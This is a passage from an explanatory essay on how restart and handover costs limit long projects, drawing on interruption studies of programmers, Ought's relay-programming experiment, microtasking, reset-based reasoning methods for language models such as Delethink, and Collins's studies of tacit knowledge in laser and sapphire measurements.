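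### When restarting takes up the whole episode

Researchers are better off than Tempus because their notes survive a break. What they lose is time at the start of each episode. Suppose every episode lasts T hours and the restart cost is r hours, leaving T − r hours for new work. A project that needs W hours of net progress then takes W/(T − r) episodes, so

total labor = W·T/(T − r)

Suppose a project needs 2,000 hours of work (W), about one person's working year, and each episode starts with one hour of getting up to speed (r). Eight-hour episodes each add seven hours of progress, so the project takes about 2,290 hours of labor, 14% more than it would without breaks. Two-hour episodes each add one hour of progress, so the total is 4,000 hours. One-hour episodes never finish the project, however many workers there are, because each worker spends the whole hour getting up to speed.

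The share of time lost depends only on the ratio of r to T. A 15-minute restart in a two-hour episode and a one-hour restart in an eight-hour episode both lose an eighth of the time. The formula therefore works in tokens as well as in hours, which suits language models because their episodes end when the context window is full. A model with a million-token window that reads 125,000 tokens of notes before starting also loses an eighth of its episode. Setting a limit on total labor and solving the formula for T gives the decomposed horizon in this simple case.

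The simple case assumes that restarting is as quick in the last month as in the first. In many projects there is more to read each month. Let P be the hours of net progress so far, and suppose that

r = 1 + 0.002P

so that every 500 hours of progress add an hour to the restart. At any point, one more hour of progress costs T/(T − r) hours of labor. Adding up that cost from the beginning of the project to the end gives

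total labor = (T/0.002) · ln[(T − 1)/(T − 1 − 0.002W)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. For eight-hour episodes and 2,000 hours of progress, this is 4,000 × ln(7/3), or about 3,390 hours. Four-hour episodes fail altogether. When P reaches 1,500, the restart takes 1 + 3 = 4 hours, and a worker spends her whole episode reading.

| Episode length | Total labor if r stays at 1 hour | Total labor if r = 1 + 0.002P |
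|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 2,050 | 2,160 |
| 8 hours | 2,290 | 3,390 |
| 6 hours | 2,400 | 4,830 |
| 4 hours | 2,670 | Never finishes; stalls at P = 1,500 |
| 2 hours | 4,000 | Never finishes; stalls at P = 500 |

Shortening episodes from eight hours to four adds only 17% to the labor if restarting always takes the same amount of time, but it makes the project impossible if restart time keeps growing. Adding people would not help, because each newcomer would also have four hours of reading to do, which would fill the whole episode. Similarly, in experiments where people solved problems in relay, some players spent a whole shift reading.

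The stall is also hard to predict from a trial lasting a month or two. In the first week, workers with four-hour episodes spend about a quarter of their time restarting, which looks tolerable. The first 4,000 hours of labor produce about 1,300 hours of progress, but the next 4,000 add fewer than 180.

All these parameters are illustrative, and nobody measured the one-hour restart or the growth rate in a real research program. Restart times would also vary between episodes, so some workers would still get something done beyond the stall point, and the project would become very slow rather than stop. The comparison between T and r is the part of the model that seems likely to hold in practice. If the necessary reading keeps growing while the episodes stay the same length, it will eventually fill the whole episode.

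### Keeping the necessary reading short

A newcomer does not have to read everything. Suppose the people running the 2,000-hour project divide it into ten modules of 200 hours. Each new worker reads the full record of the current module, plus an overview of the rest that always takes 12 minutes, however many modules are complete. Her restart cost is now

r = 1.2 + 0.002 × (progress within the current module)

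which never exceeds 1.6 hours. Four-hour episodes, which stalled before, now finish the project in about 3,080 hours. Even if writing up each completed module took another 20 hours, the total would be about 3,280, slightly less than eight-hour episodes needed with the undivided record.

Dividing work into modules keeps r bounded only if a worker can safely ignore the details of the finished modules. Simon calls a system that allows this nearly decomposable. The parts within each subsystem affect one another strongly, while the subsystems affect one another weakly but not negligibly. His example is a perfectly insulated building with well-insulated walls between its rooms and flimsy partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, those in the same room will be nearly equal after a few hours, although the rooms may still differ widely. One thermometer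 per room is then enough to describe the building's temperatures.

Over a few hours, each room behaves almost independently of the others. Over several days, the rooms affect one another only through their overall temperatures. A module of research has this property if later work depends only on its result, not on how anyone reached it. The lemmas of the PFR formalization had this property to an unusual degree, since a volunteer could use someone else's lemma knowing only its exact statement.

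Grouping can greatly reduce how much someone has to understand. If any of a watch's 1,000 parts could affect any other, there would be 499,500 pairs to consider. Hora's 111 groups of ten contain 4,995 pairs in total, and someone working on one group has to think about 45. Similarly, if a research team files 1,000 finished results in groups of ten, and those groups in larger groups of ten, a reader looking for one result reads ten headings at each of three levels, or 30 lines.

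But this arrangement hides some information. Simon points out that an outline shows how the major parts relate to each other and how the details within each part relate, but not how a detail in one part relates to a detail in another, so those links tend to get lost. In research, they can be the most valuable thing in the record. If the usual story of Wiles's proof is right, the connection between his two failed approaches was one such link.

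Simon also gives a reason why some histories are hard to shorten. A description can be much shorter than the thing it describes only if that thing has some redundancy. He completely describes a square of 64 letters in 35 symbols by naming the small blocks that recur in it. If no part of a structure can be inferred from any other part, no complete description can be shorter than the structure itself.

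Once Krebs understood his results, three reactions accounted for months of gas readings in his notebook. Anyone taking over his work in June 1932 could have started from those reactions, but in January they would have had to look through many of the readings, because nothing yet summarized them. The effort needed to restart may therefore rise while a problem is open and drop sharply when somebody solves part of it, whereas in the model it grows steadily. A project can stall if its episodes are too short to get through the reading that accumulates just before such a drop.

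### How long programmers take to resume

The most useful measurements of people resuming complicated work come from programming. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analyzed records of 85 programmers doing their ordinary jobs. Twelve worked at one industrial site and used Microsoft's Visual Studio. The other 73 were volunteers who used Eclipse, another program for writing code. The software had logged about 4.5 million events, such as edits and moves from one file to another. They treated any gap of 15 minutes or more as a break between sessions, which gave them 9,899 sessions.

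The main measure was the edit lag, the time between a programmer's return to work and her first change to the code. Among sessions that lasted at least a minute, 5,175 contained at least one edit. The lag was under a minute in only 10% of these and over 30 minutes in about 30%.

The Visual Studio logs also recorded where the programmers looked. In 1,213 sessions, they began editing without first looking elsewhere in the code only 7.5% of the time. Otherwise they typically visited between 2 and 12 places before changing anything, with a mean of 7. Those who picked up in the method (a named block of code) that they had last edited tended to get going sooner:

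| Time to first edit | Resuming in the last method edited | Looking elsewhere first |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 minute | 35% | 16% |
| 1 to 5 minutes | 22% | 25% |
| 5 to 15 minutes | 23% | 22% |
| 15 to 30 minutes | 12% | 18% |
| Longer | 8% | 19% |

Parnin's *Programmer Interrupted*, a summary for working programmers, puts the time needed to start editing again at 10 to 15 minutes. It also applies the 10% figure to programmers interrupted while editing a method. In the original paper, that figure covers every session with an edit, and the 35% in the table is the closest match to the situation he describes.

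Edit lag is an imperfect measure of the time it takes to resume work. A programmer starting a new task would spend time thinking before her first edit, and this can't be distinguished in the logs from recovering an old train of thought. Parnin and Rugaber therefore treat their figures as an upper bound. Some gaps may not have been breaks, because a programmer searching the web for example code would have left no trace in the log. Edit lag can also understate the time needed to resume. About 31% of the sessions longer than a minute contained no edit, so the distribution omits anyone who spent half an hour trying to resume and then gave up. A programmer may also have made her first edit before she had recovered everything she needed.

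Most of these programmers needed several minutes to resume after a pause, so restarting takes time even after the most favorable kind of break. But they all still remembered the project. A programmer who looks at seven places in a large body of code presumably chooses them from memory. After a reset, someone with the same skills would need a note listing those places or would have to search for them. But a language model can read seven files in seconds. The study therefore can't be used to calculate r for an AI agent, and it is unclear whether the programmers' figure would be too high or too low.

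We don't know how much of the programmers' recovery came from memory and how much from the screen. In most theories of resumption, people retrieve their goals from memory. Dario Salvucci disputed this for many kinds of task in a 2010 paper on reconstructing a task's context (abstract on Sciweavers' *task resumption* page). If he is right, people returning to their own work behave partly like newcomers, and human pauses are better evidence about resets than they seem.

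Some experiments that Parnin and Rugaber review show that surroundings affect how well people resume a task. In one, people took longer to resume after the experimenters moved the mouse cursor from the last button the person had clicked to a corner of the screen. None of them would have thought to write down where the cursor was. In another, written notes helped people recall what they were doing, but people who wrote them recalled the details around the task less well than people who made mental notes.

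People also lose less when an interruption comes just after they complete a subtask, since they have fewer half-finished thoughts to recover. This is the same advantage Hora had, but measured in an office. It suggests that an agent nearing the end of its window would do better to stop after the last finished piece than to start another it can't finish. According to Parnin's summary, programmers often need at least seven minutes to go from high memory load to a good stopping place, so a worker needs some warning before an episode ends.

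Programmers prepare for breaks in their work. In *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, DeLine and Parnin (2010) surveyed 371 programmers and found that they relied heavily on notes in several media. According to Parnin's summary, some also leave a deliberate error in the code so that it will not compile until they deal with the unfinished job. But few programmers formally break their work into subtasks. In Eclipse usage data for November 2008, Parnin and Rugaber counted 11,206 people who had opened a list of tasks and 22 who had created a subtask. Human projects evidently get by without the detailed written plans that a chain of short-lived workers would need, presumably because the programmers remember most of the plan.

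The widely quoted figure of 23 minutes measures how long people spent away from an interrupted task, not how long they took to regain concentration. *No Task Left Behind* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005) reports detailed observations of 24 information workers. Gloria Mark later told Gallup that people resumed 81.9% of interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds. Mark and colleagues found that people did more than two other things before returning, so using 23 minutes as r would count the break as part of the restart.

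People misjudge what disrupts them, so surveys are not a safe substitute for measurement. *Task Interruption in Software Development Projects* (2018) compared records of interrupted tasks with a survey of developers. The developers believed that interruptions from other people were more disruptive, but the records suggested that breaks they chose themselves were worse for every type of task. The study also found programming and testing more vulnerable to interruption than designing a system's architecture or user interface, so the effect of stopping and restarting varies even within software development.

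*Task Interruptions in Requirements Engineering* (2017) cites earlier research showing that the longer a person is away from a task, the longer she needs to reconstruct the state of the problem. For a language model resuming after a reset, the size and quality of the record of earlier work matter, but the length of the break matters only if the project changed in the meantime.

Research on interruptions therefore provides the least information about how quickly restarting gets harder as a project goes on, which determines whether short episodes stall. Parnin and Rugaber do not report how the delay before a programmer's first edit varies with project age, although logs like theirs could be used to measure it. If the delay were longer in a project's second year than in its second month, that would be evidence that restarting gets harder. It would probably underestimate the difficulty for a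 newcomer, because the programmers would have spent those two years learning the project.

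## Experiments that split problem solving into short shifts

Experimenters can cause interruptions rather than wait for them. They stop each worker after a fixed time, give the unfinished problem to someone else, and count how many problems the chain of workers solves. A few groups have tried this with people, and since 2025 others have done something similar with language models, whose shifts can be as short as a few pages of text.

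Much of the interest in these experiments comes from factored cognition, the hypothesis that a group can solve a complex problem by repeatedly dividing it into smaller ones until each piece is self-contained and easier than the original. Someone working on one piece of a hard physics problem, for example, should be able to finish it without having seen the whole problem or even knowing that it concerns physics. Everybody on an ordinary team knows what the project is, so the success of ordinary teams doesn't show whether the hypothesis is true.

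AI safety researchers took up the hypothesis because recording ten minutes of a person's work is much easier than recording ten years of it. A developer might train a model to imitate good ten-minute work, then combine many copies into a more capable system, hoping the system would stay as trustworthy as its parts. Such a system can compete with others only if long problems can be solved in ten-minute pieces.

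### Ten minutes each

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, proposed a game he called relay programming. The first player receives a hard programming problem by email and has ten minutes to write the email that the second player will receive. The chain continues until somebody solves the problem. He imagined the players keeping a stack of jobs at the top of the email: investigate approach A and write up how promising it looks, do the same for B and C, then read the write-ups and pursue the best one.

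He expected the slowdown to depend on the kind of work. He thought he could build the visible part of a web application in ten-minute pieces with less than twice the labor. But he doubted that any number of ten-minute copies of himself could turn a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French without translation tools. He also expected shift length to matter, since ten-second shifts seemed impossible and two-week shifts much easier.

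Ought, a research organization, ran the game from September to November 2018 with 103 volunteer programmers. The problems came from Project Euler, a website whose puzzles require a mathematical insight and a working program. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document for notes and a shared code editor, then passed both to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The website checks answers automatically, so Ought could tell whether each chain of players had solved its problem.

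The players started 40 problems, 25 of which had chains of more than five people. They solved four in 48 hours of total work. Ought estimated that a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Even at 90 minutes each, 48 hours would be enough for 32 problems.

Ought described four of the chains in some detail. The times below assume that every player used the full ten minutes.

| Problem | Players' turns | Relay time | Result |
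|---|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 | 30 minutes | Solved |
| Empty Chairs | 7 | 70 minutes | Unsolved, but with significant progress |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | 130 minutes | Answer off by 0.00000001 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | 410 minutes | Unsolved |

Prize Strings took no longer than the estimate for someone working alone. The longest chain used more than four times the upper estimate and still failed. For the unsolved problems, the relay time is only a lower bound on the time the chain would have needed.

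Ought's team thought one small error had probably contributed to the failure of the 41-player chain. In a step number, neighboring digits differ by one, and a pandigital number contains all ten digits, so 9876543210 is both. The players' program used true-or-false flags to record which digits a number contained, and one line wrongly set the flag for the first digit to false. The program would therefore have treated 9876543210 as lacking a 9. The team thought ten minutes was too short to find one bad line in a complicated program, and the line was still there at the end of the chain.

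Yet 9876543210 is the only pandigital step number with ten digits or fewer. If the rest of the program was right, running it on that range would have given zero instead of one. A successor could have run this check in about a minute if someone had left it in the notes.

One player later said that the notes from earlier players were sometimes a ten-page list of everything they had tried, with no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the notes took the entire ten minutes. The player made the most progress when earlier players had left a specific job to do. In one problem about prime numbers, the job was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime. This fitted into ten minutes and required no understanding of the rest of the problem, so it was self-contained in the strict sense that factored cognition requires.

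The players also invented ways to shorten the reading, striking out text and adding specially formatted labels so that the next person could decide what to skip. On one problem, several players spent their turns tidying the document and writing out next steps. A reader of the results suggested telling one player in every few to only edit. One of the players replied that at least one chain had thought of this too, but Ought never tested whether it helped.

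Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person on problems like these. Nobody ran a rigorous comparison, and players might have improved with practice. Most players worked on only a few problems, while a smaller group did much of the work but spread it thinly over all 40 problems. Fifteen problems got five turns or fewer, or at most 50 minutes of work, which could easily be too little for a single expert. Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, said afterward that he could not tell whether the problems, the teams or the software had made the relay so hard.

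The relay was also a loose test of factored cognition, because every player could read the original problem and all the notes. In 2019 Ought moved on to Mosaic, software that arranges subproblems in a tree and shows each worker only one of them.

### Fifteen-minute programming jobs

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, by Aghayi and LaToza, tested a milder kind of splitting. In four-hour sessions, 28 developers worked on the same small online-shopping service. Fourteen worked alone in the usual way, from a list of nine issues. The other 14 formed two crowds of seven and worked on microtasks, each limited to 15 minutes.

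In each microtask, a developer saw a single function, its description, and whatever others had already written for it. She chose one behavior the function still lacked, wrote a test for it, and wrote code to pass the test. Another developer reviewed the change. The software assigned microtasks at random, so several strangers might work on one function in turn.

A crowd of seven developers completed 5.76 times as much work as one developer working alone. Individual productivity fell by a factor of 1.3, or a little under a quarter. Four reviewers who did not know which condition each program came from found no significant difference in code quality.

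In the study, microtask developers finished their first job in 44 minutes on average, while developers working alone took 164 minutes. Much of this gap reflects the size of the job, since the first microtask contained seven lines of code and the first ordinary issue contained 51. The time until a developer wrote her first line is a fairer comparison. It was 39 minutes for microtask developers and 52 for those working alone.

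The microtask developers lost a quarter of their time, a much better result than the relay's, but they started from a better position. The experimenters had already divided the service into functions and described what each should do, and they did not count that work. The developers' task was therefore more like formalizing the PFR proof, where volunteers received exact statements, than like searching for a proof. The tests and reviews also gave each small change some protection against the kind of error that went uncorrected through 41 players.

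The estimate of 5.76 is rough because it comes from only two crowds. The two conditions also differed in several ways, including the programming tools and the feedback from colleagues. The study did not cover designing new software or maintaining old software, where a change in one place can break something far away. A developer who sees one function at a time would probably struggle most with those jobs.

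### Getting better without understanding

Some work can improve as it passes along a chain of people, even though none of them understands why. Maxime Derex and colleagues gave people a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes and asked them to make it roll down a track faster. Each person had five tries, and the next person in the chain received only the last two arrangements of the weights and the speeds they produced.

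The wheels got faster from person to person, but the people at the end of a chain understood the physics no better than those at the beginning. In another version, participants could also pass on a theory of what made the wheel fast. Receiving a theory could hold the next person back, and the researchers suspected that it made people stop experimenting too early.

This is some evidence against the view that a successor must inherit her predecessor's understanding. It also complicates the usual advice to record reasons as well as results, since a confidently written wrong reason may be worse than none. But the wheel was unusually easy to improve by trial and error. A participant could change one weight slightly, see within seconds whether the change had helped, and copy the better arrangement exactly. Krebs had similarly quick feedback from his liver slices, but Wiles had to work without it.

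### Delethink: reasoning with regular resets

Experimenters can run a much more controlled version of the relay with language models, because they can give the next shift to an exact copy of the same model. Reasoning models are trained to write out a long train of thought before answering, and they normally have access to all of that text as they continue it. In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) removed most of it at regular intervals.

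Their method, Delethink, divides the reasoning into chunks:

1. The model receives the question and writes up to 8,000 tokens (8K).
2. If it has not finished, the software clears the context window.
3. The software puts back the question, followed by the last 4K tokens that the model wrote.
4. The model writes up to 4K more tokens. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat until it answers or reaches the limit on chunks.

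Let q be the question, yₗ the text the model writes in chunk l, and m the number of tokens carried over. The model starts chunk l with the text xₗ, where

x₁ = q

xₗ = q ⊕ (last m tokens of yₗ₋₁) for l = 2, 3, …

and ⊕ means joining one text to the end of another. The software also keeps the first hundred tokens of the first chunk, in case they contain a plan. If C is the size of a chunk and I the maximum number of chunks, the longest possible train of thought is

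C + (I − 1)(C − m)

With C = 8K, m = 4K and I = 5, this comes to 24K tokens. The following table shows what the model can see along the way, leaving aside the question and the opening hundred tokens:

| Chunk | Carried over | Newly written | Already deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 0–8K | Nothing |
| 2 | 4K–8K | 8K–12K | 0–4K |
| 3 | 8K–12K | 12K–16K | 0–8K |
| 4 | 12K–16K | 16K–20K | 0–12K |
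| 5 | 16K–20K | 20K–24K | 0–16K |

By the last chunk, two-thirds of the reasoning has been discarded. A result from the beginning is still available only if the model has restated it in every chunk since. The paper's title comes from the mathematical term "Markovian", which describes a process whose next step depends only on its present state. Each break is a full reset, because the software also discards the model's internal calculations about the earlier text and carries over only words.

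Aghajohari and colleagues trained a small model with 1.5 billion weights to work this way, using about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries each problem several times and the software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. An attempt earned one point for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise, and all its chunks shared the credit. The training therefore rewarded ending each chunk with text that helped in the next, although nobody specified what that text should say.

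For comparison, the same model was trained on the same problems with 24K tokens of unbroken reasoning. The Delethink version matched or beat it on three sets of competition problems, and did as well or slightly better on graduate-level science questions and programming. A third version, limited to 8K unbroken tokens, scored 5.5% below Delethink, so the reasoning after the first reset improved Delethink's results.

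The gap widened when the researchers let the models reason for longer than in training. The unbroken version soon stopped improving, while Delethink kept improving up to 128K tokens. It needed up to 140K tokens, or more than 30 resets, to solve some problems from a 2025 mathematics competition.

Delethink was meant mainly to save computation. A standard language model relates each new token to every earlier token in its context, so the computation for this step grows with the square of the text's length. If n tokens take n² units of computation, ten times as many take 100n² without breaks. Delethink would cover the same length in about 20 chunks of about n² units each, or 20n² altogether. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training with Delethink at an average of 96K tokens would take seven months on a single Nvidia H100 chip, compared with 27 months without breaks.

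Delethink needs slightly more computation than unbroken reasoning below roughly 30K tokens, because restarting makes the model process most tokens twice, once when it writes them and again when it rereads them. Half of each chunk after the first is old text, but rereading takes far less than half of the time because models read much faster than they write, an advantage the relay players did not have.

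### How much the next chunk needs

Aghajohari and colleagues also tested carryovers of 1K to 7K tokens on models without Delethink training, keeping the 8K chunk and the total amount of thinking fixed. Each of three R1-Distill models did about equally well across that range. Qwen3 30B-A3B, a larger model from another developer, did better with a bigger carryover on two mathematics competitions and on programming. It had trained with a much longer context window, so it may have learned to use text from further back.

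Chunk size mattered more. In the trained 1.5-billion-weight model, 4K chunks did slightly worse than 8K chunks, and 2K chunks did clearly worse, though still better than the model before training. Without training, models with 2K chunks almost never reached a final answer within their budget. They kept writing but seldom got far enough in one chunk to conclude anything.

Two larger models, Qwen3 30B-A3B and GPT-OSS 120B, needed longer chunks. Without special training, they recovered most of their normal performance with 16K chunks but did worse with 8K chunks. The smallest workable chunk therefore depended on both the model and the problem.

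The researchers chose crosswords to find a task that would break the method. A solver must keep track of the whole grid and every word found so far, which can take more space than the carryover allows. The two larger models did about as well with resets as without them on 7 × 7 puzzles, but did worse with resets on 14 × 14 puzzles. A person would avoid this problem by writing the answers in the grid. Under Delethink, the models could write a grid only in the text they were about to lose, so the result is evidence about small carryovers more than about resets themselves. An agent that could save the grid to a file might do much better.

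Keeping the whole record does not guarantee a good restart either. In a separate test, when a model finished early, the researchers cut off its answer, added the word "Wait" and made it continue with all its earlier reasoning in view. As they repeated this, the 1.5-billion-weight model thought for longer and its accuracy steadily fell. In one case, it correctly answered 113 and gave the same answer after two restarts. On the third, it reopened steps it had already settled, which nothing in the record marked as finished, and ended with 15.

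### Later tests, and notes in place of raw text

Delethink passes on the end of the model's reasoning unedited. Most of the follow-up work in 2026 instead has the model, or a second model, write a summary. In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, Cao and Xie (2026) compared the two methods on a deliberately simple task, solving 64 unrelated multiplication problems in order. They used the model that Aghajohari and colleagues had started from, without further training. They cut its reasoning every 2,048 tokens and let it carry over at most 256.

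| What the model carries over | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Everything (no breaks) | 46.9% |
| First 100 and last 156 tokens, as in Delethink | 70.7% |
| Untrained summary plus last 128 tokens | 72.9% |
| Last 256 tokens | 74.0% |
| Trained summary plus last 128 tokens | 82.2% |
| Exact statement of progress plus last 128 tokens | 87.5% |

This confirms that a model can do better with resets than without them, but the comparison makes splitting look better than it is. In the top row, the model without resets got fewer than 5% of the last problems right, although they were no harder than the first, because its own earlier text, which a reset removes, was interfering. The bottom row is a better standard for judging a handover, since those runs had the same breaks and a perfect note of where the model had got to. The Delethink-style carryover scored about 17 percentage points lower than those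 runs.

The summaries had a problem similar to one the relay players faced. In one run, the untrained summarizer presented the multiplication in progress as the whole assignment, so the model solved it and stopped. Only 51.8% of the untrained summaries recorded which problems were done, compared with 90.0% after training. Even when the parts of a task are independent, the next worker needs to know which are finished and which remain.

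There is still no direct comparison of summaries and raw text on competition problems. *InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a method in which the model decides when to stop and summarize, was more accurate than Delethink on two competitions throughout training.

The comparison is only suggestive, because Yan and colleagues copied Delethink's scores from the original paper instead of running it again. They also tried windows of 4K, 6K and 8K tokens, and the longer ones generally gave better results. They point out that one poor summary early on can spoil everything that follows, a risk that raw text avoids.

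*Test-time Recursive Thinking* (2026) reports a less favorable result for Markovian thinking, which nearly matched the baseline with 32K tokens of context but leveled off at about 93% with 128K or more. However, the version tested accumulated earlier answers in the context, whereas Delethink deletes old text. The result is therefore evidence against accumulating raw records, but little evidence about Delethink. The paper's method keeps a short list of what worked and what to avoid, which takes up less than 1.5% of the context.

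A summary that looks complete can still omit something. *MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trained models to replace each block of reasoning, about 1,150 tokens on average, with a note of about 194 tokens. The largest model's score on a 2026 mathematics competition fell only from 75.2% to 72.6%. However, after deleting each block, the software kept the internal calculations the model had made while writing the note, when the block was still in its context. When the researchers recomputed these calculations from the note alone, accuracy on an older competition dropped by 15 percentage points.

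So some of the information had been passed on outside the words of the notes. The drop may be partly because the models had learned to rely on this hidden channel. They might have written fuller notes if they had been trained without it. Delethink has no such channel and still works, though it passes on thousands of tokens of raw text. Good notes were also hard to produce. When Kontonis and colleagues prepared their training examples, only 28% of first drafts met their standard. The others often lacked a formula or an intermediate value. After a second model criticized the drafts and the first revised them, 92% met the standard.

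Another remedy is to keep the full text available. In an example from *LightThinker++* (2026), a model had worked out that a character in a word problem owned two Lego sets, but the compressed record did not reliably preserve this. The model reopened the original passage and continued. This remedy works when the model can detect that something is missing.

### Why the models did better than the relay players

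The four main experiments imposed quite different breaks:

| | Relay | Microtasks | Wheel | Delethink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who continues | A stranger | Often a stranger | A stranger | The same model |
| What the next worker receives | The problem, all notes and code | One function, its description and tests | Two designs and their speeds | The question and the last m tokens |
| Practice at handing over | A few turns at most for many players | A short tutorial | None | About a million attempts |
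| Feedback during the work | Whatever tests the players ran | Tests and reviews | A speed after every try | None until the final answer |

The model trained with Delethink had far more practice than any relay player. Its training ran for 1,000 steps with 1,024 attempts in each, and every attempt that ended in a correct answer reinforced the way the model had written its carryover. Ought suspected that experience would help the relay players too.

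Training cannot be the whole explanation, though, because models also coped with resets when they had no Delethink training. The 1.5-billion-weight model scored 37.2% on a 2024 competition with resets and 29.3% without. A model nearly ten times as large scored 71.8% with resets and 68.9% without. Aghajohari and colleagues suspect that part of the smaller model's gain came from thinking longer, since a model that sees only a short text has no sign that its budget is running out.

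A likelier reason is that a reasoning model does much of its work in writing, so the carryover contains the last stretch of the work itself, including half-finished sums and doubts. Relay players thought for several minutes and then wrote down a small part of their thinking for someone else. The next model also had the same skills and habits as the last, and could continue in mid-sentence. The relay's poor results may therefore overstate how much resets hurt an AI's performance, and Delethink's good results are weak evidence about handing work to a different person or a different model.

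### From puzzles to research

The competition problems in these experiments are short compared with research problems. Many come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which gives contestants three hours for 15 problems, an average of 12 minutes each. Even 140K tokens of reasoning would fill only about a seventh of the million-token context windows of the larger Claude models. Delethink is good evidence that a model can continue a train of thought after losing most of it, but these problems didn't need to be split to fit in one episode.

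Each problem also comes with a complete question, which the software restores after every reset. In research, the question often changes. Krebs began by asking which substances raised urea output and ended by asking how one molecule of ornithine could produce so much of it. If the software had restored his original question each morning, he would have needed notes explaining why it was no longer the right one.

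Training models to hand over research would be harder too. Delethink's training used about a million attempts with answers a computer could check, and nobody can run a two-year project a million times. Cao and Xie partly avoid this problem by rewarding a summary when the model continues from it much as it would have continued from the full text, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Their summarizer trained on only 4K tokens of reasoning at a time, yet with a budget of 128K it raised accuracy on competition problems by 10 percentage points over unbroken reasoning. But this reward depends only on the next stretch of work, so it gives no credit for preserving an oddity that will start to matter months later.

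Shlegeris's question about how the slowdown depends on shift length remains open for people, since Ought tried only ten-minute shifts and Aghayi and LaToza only a 15-minute limit. Models have been tested on the same problems with a few chunk lengths. 8K and 4K chunks worked about equally well for the smallest model, while 2K chunks left most attempts unfinished. A similar experiment on research would give three groups of comparable agents the same month-long project, split into episodes of an hour, a day or a week, and compare the total labor each group needed.

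## Knowledge that written records leave out

A reset or handover loses whatever the last worker knew but never wrote down. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, thought people could not write some of this knowledge down. A person can ride a bicycle without being able to explain how she keeps her balance. The best-known wording of the idea, "we can know more than we can tell", comes from Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension*.

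Polanyi's explanation is that people attend to one thing by relying on many others without attending to them. A reader follows the meaning of a sentence by relying on the shapes of the letters, and if she stares at a single letter, she loses the meaning. People can say what they attend to, he argues, but are unsure or ignorant of what they rely on. A researcher writing notes at the end of an episode would therefore record what she was attending to and miss some of what guided her.

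But perhaps she could have recorded more of it with extra effort, or if someone had asked her the right questions. Several studies of workers who had to copy or resume something from records give some idea of how much of the missing knowledge could not be put into words and how much nobody had thought to write down.

### Copying a laser

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied laboratories that were trying to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defense laboratory had announced in early 1970. The laser was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

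None of the people interviewed had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished drafts and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Whom they talked to also mattered. Two people described failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

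Some of the gaps were deliberate. The early articles were mainly meant to establish who was first, and laboratories that saw each other as competitors answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. One scientist said he told "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth".

Other gaps existed because the builders themselves did not know what mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives the example of a laser's circuit diagram, which shows which parts connect but not how far apart they are. Anyone working from the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, making the lead to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

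Records could also make the job look harder than it was. For one laser model, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be very precise. One laboratory found them impossible to make. Another filed them roughly to shape using templates, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminum banister rail. Both of these lasers worked. Collins estimated that cooperation between the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

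The study shows that these records were not enough, but it doesn't show that better ones would have failed. A worker writing for her own successor has no reason to hide anything. Some laboratories also learned partly by telephone, which conveys only words but lets the caller ask about what has just gone wrong. Contact wasn't always necessary. A British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians with a more complicated version, which suggests that a capable group can sometimes work out for itself what it can't copy.

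Even the experts had trouble with the lasers, so some of the knowledge missing from the written record was knowledge that nobody had. One group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work and gave up. According to one scientist, the big lasers worked perhaps one day in five.

### Measuring the Q of sapphire

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, examined a harder case, in which he could compare what the experts did with what they had published. A material's quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly its vibrations die away. The crystals in this case vibrated about 40,000 times a second. At that rate, the vibration takes about 37 minutes to fall to half its size if Q is 400 million, and less than five minutes if Q is 50 million.

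For about 20 years, a team at Moscow State University had reported Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire. Physicists elsewhere wanted sapphire mirrors for detecting gravitational waves, but until 1999 none of them had measured a Q above about 50 million. In the summer of 1998, members of a Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and then a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov spent a week in Glasgow. They still did not measure a high Q. Checkhov returned the following summer, and after another week he and the group measured a Q of more than 100 million. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

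To make the measurement, the experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and records how quickly the ringing fades. Energy that escapes through the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the reading too low, so most of the skill lies in preventing losses. The Glasgow group learned several things from watching Checkhov:

| | Glasgow's earlier practice | Checkhov's practice | Could a note have explained it? |
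|---|---|---|---|
| Pumping out the air | About two and a half hours before every run | About half as long for exploratory runs | Yes |
| Length of the thread | About as long as in a full-scale detector | As short as possible | Yes |
| Material | Steel piano wire | Fine silk, with polished tungsten for a final measurement | Yes, except how much to polish the tungsten |
| Grease on the thread | A laboratory grease | Lard, or grease from his own skin | Yes, except how much to use |
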